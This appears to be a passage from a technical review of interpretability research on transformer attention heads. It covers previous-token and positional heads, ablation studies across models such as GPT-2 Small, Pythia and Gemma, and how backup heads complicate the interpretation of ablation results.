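This happens because the mixed vectors of neighboring squares contain some of the same original vectors. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their cosines start near 0. After mixing, two adjacent central squares each contain a quarter of the other's vector, which gives them a cosine of 0.4. Two diagonal central squares share two neighbors and have a cosine of 0.1. Squares more than two steps apart still have cosines near 0. A plot that places similar vectors close together will therefore recover the grid.

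Individual vectors fit this account too. When "math" followed "plane", its vector tended to lie between the averages for the two words. But a real head transforms what it copies before adding it. The formula also doesn't explain why the map becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the walk.

In a replication on a personal blog, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome disputes the idea that the map is only a by-product. Projecting out a three-dimensional subspace built from the map directions of ten walks lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while projecting out a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and also projecting out the map subspace lowered it to 20%, about chance.

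The model evidently uses something in that subspace, but it may not be the map. If the neighbor-mixing explanation is right, the map directions consist of the 16 words' own vectors, so removing them may also make the current word harder to identify, which alone would disrupt an induction circuit. The random control cannot rule this out because it removes so little of each vector. A better control would remove three other directions that distinguish the 16 words equally well but do not reflect their places in the grid.

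### Other models and tasks

Removing previous-token heads also affects a different task in Gemma-2 9B. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave the model addition examples in which every answer was one too high, and the model learned to continue the pattern. When its previous-token heads were ablated, it returned almost completely to ordinary addition. In two pairs of these heads (31.4 and 31.5, and 38.6 and 38.7), the two heads had opposing effects, so removing only one could give a misleading picture of the pair's combined effect.

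*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and tested them on artificial repeated sequences.

| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The direction of the effect is the same in all three models, but accuracy started so low that the result adds only modest support. In OLMoE, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing positional heads.

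### Heads that write position

Adler and colleagues also found heads in GPT-2 Small that write information about position into the residual stream. To find them, they predicted each head's output from averages that ignore the order of the tokens, then measured how far the real output departed from the prediction:

$$\bar S=\operatorname{mean}_s\big[1-\cos(\bar z_s,\hat z_s)\big].$$

Here z̄ₛ is the head's average output when the current token is s, and ẑₛ is the predicted average, both after subtracting the mean over all tokens. Five of the seven highest-scoring heads were positional, four in the second layer (1.2, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.10) and one in the third (2.7). For a given current token, position explains 90–99% of the variation in these heads' output.

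Heads 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7 mostly attend to the start token. That token's value is the same wherever the head reads it from, so only the amount of attention, which changes smoothly with position, can indicate the current position. In head 1.3, the position embedding explains 99.6% of the variation in attention to the start token. The head's output therefore acts like a fixed vector scaled according to position.

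The five heads write mostly along directions that the original position embeddings do not use. Adler and colleagues found a 20-dimensional subspace that holds 88% of the variation in the heads' combined positional output. They projected that subspace out of those heads alone and left the original embeddings in place.

| Projection | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Position subspace, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
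| Same subspace, from second-layer heads that do not write into it | 0.0003 |
| Random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The loss increase of 0.0117 nats raises perplexity by only about 1.2%, but it is about 11 times the effect of removing a random subspace. Loss rose most for tokens inside numbers (0.028 nats), rose by 0.016 nats for tokens that start a word, and fell by 0.006 nats for later pieces of a word. The model therefore seems to use this signal mainly to continue sequences, including numbers, and not to join word pieces. Both controls probably removed much less of the heads' output than the main test did, so the 11-fold ratio is less informative than the differences between kinds of token.

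Four of the five heads don't attend like previous-token heads. Three attend to the start token, and head 1.10 spreads its attention over distances up to 161 tokens. The fifth, head 1.2, usually attends to the token just before the current one, as a previous-token head does, but it mainly copies that token's position instead of its content. The previous-token heads that Adler and colleagues name (0.7, 1.0, 2.3 and 2.5) are near the bottom of their ranking. The content such a head copies, averaged over many texts, reflects common word pairs, which the prediction already includes.

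The two groups may still be connected. Projecting out the subspace changed attention patterns mainly in the third layer, which contains head 2.2, and that head uses position information rebuilt by the first layers. But the rebuilt helix lies in nearly the same directions as the original embeddings, while the five heads write mostly in new directions, so the two signals may be separate.

Adler and colleagues found no similar group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B. They attribute this to RoPE, which keeps absolute position out of the values that heads copy.

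### Overlapping lists and backup heads

Two groups of heads are hard to compare if some heads belong to both. On Arditi's test sequences, a head could attend to the previous token throughout the first copy and to the induction target throughout the second. Its previous-token score would be about 0.49 and its induction score 1, so it could rank high on both scores. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found no overlap between its two groups in Pythia 1B but found some in OLMo and OLMoE.

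One remedy is to exclude the shared heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with heads that carry task information, and excludes the top 2% of each list when choosing heads from the other. Random controls should also come from the same layers as the heads being tested, as in one test from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), because removing an early head changes the input to more of the model than removing a late one. Arditi drew the random heads from all layers, so part of the difference between removing those and removing previous-token heads could be due to depth.

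Other heads can also hide the effect of removing a head. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-copying heads they had found in GPT-2 Small, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, was the cause. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers also compensated for a missing attention layer in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B and found it common in later layers but incomplete.

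*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether this is repair. In the name task, some heads work against the correct answer even in the intact model, partly offsetting the heads that support it. When the supporting heads weaken, the opposing heads weaken too, which can look like a response to damage. Zero and mean ablation change the supporting signal by different amounts, sometimes moving it outside its normal range. The amount of apparent repair therefore depends partly on the ablation method.

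Redundancy among previous-token heads is a simpler problem. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found three of them in the first layer of a small model. Any one of the three was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. If either of two heads is enough for a task, the model fails only when both are removed, so testing heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Li's RoPE ablations may have missed some heads because they changed one head at a time. Removing heads in groups, as Arditi did, reduces the problem.

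### Evidence for heads at other distances

The causal evidence is much stronger for previous-token heads than for other distance-based heads because they have been tested in several large models, on several tasks and with more than one kind of intervention. Some of the most direct evidence is a substitution experiment on two-layer models, published by Olsson and colleagues, in which exact attention to the previous token worked almost as well as the learned head. "Attend one token back" therefore describes the attention pattern of those heads nearly completely. A similar idealized rule for the induction head recovered only about 65% of the loss difference, or 75% with longer matches included.

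The best evidence for other distances comes from smaller or more specialized models. It includes the wider left context in the translation models and the look-back-two head, which mattered for matching longer sequences in a two-layer model. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) trained six- and eight-layer RoPE models on a task that requires position. Zeroing a single early head destroyed their accuracy, while removing any other head made little difference. One head can therefore do most of a model's positional reasoning, but the loss of accuracy does not show which offset that head uses.

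No published study appears to have ranked the heads of a large language model by their attention at offset 2 or 3 and then removed them. The choice of task may be part of the reason. In the grid walk, the valid next words depend only on the current word, so a head that attends two positions back adds little. Such a head also adds little in most tests with repeated random tokens, because a single matching token is usually enough to find the right continuation.

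A fairer test would use sequences in which the next token depends on the last two, like those used to test the look-back-two head. The experimenter could leave the strongest previous-token heads in place, remove the other heads with the most attention at offset 2, and compare the result with removing random heads from the same layers. A separate run with the previous-token heads removed would check for chains.
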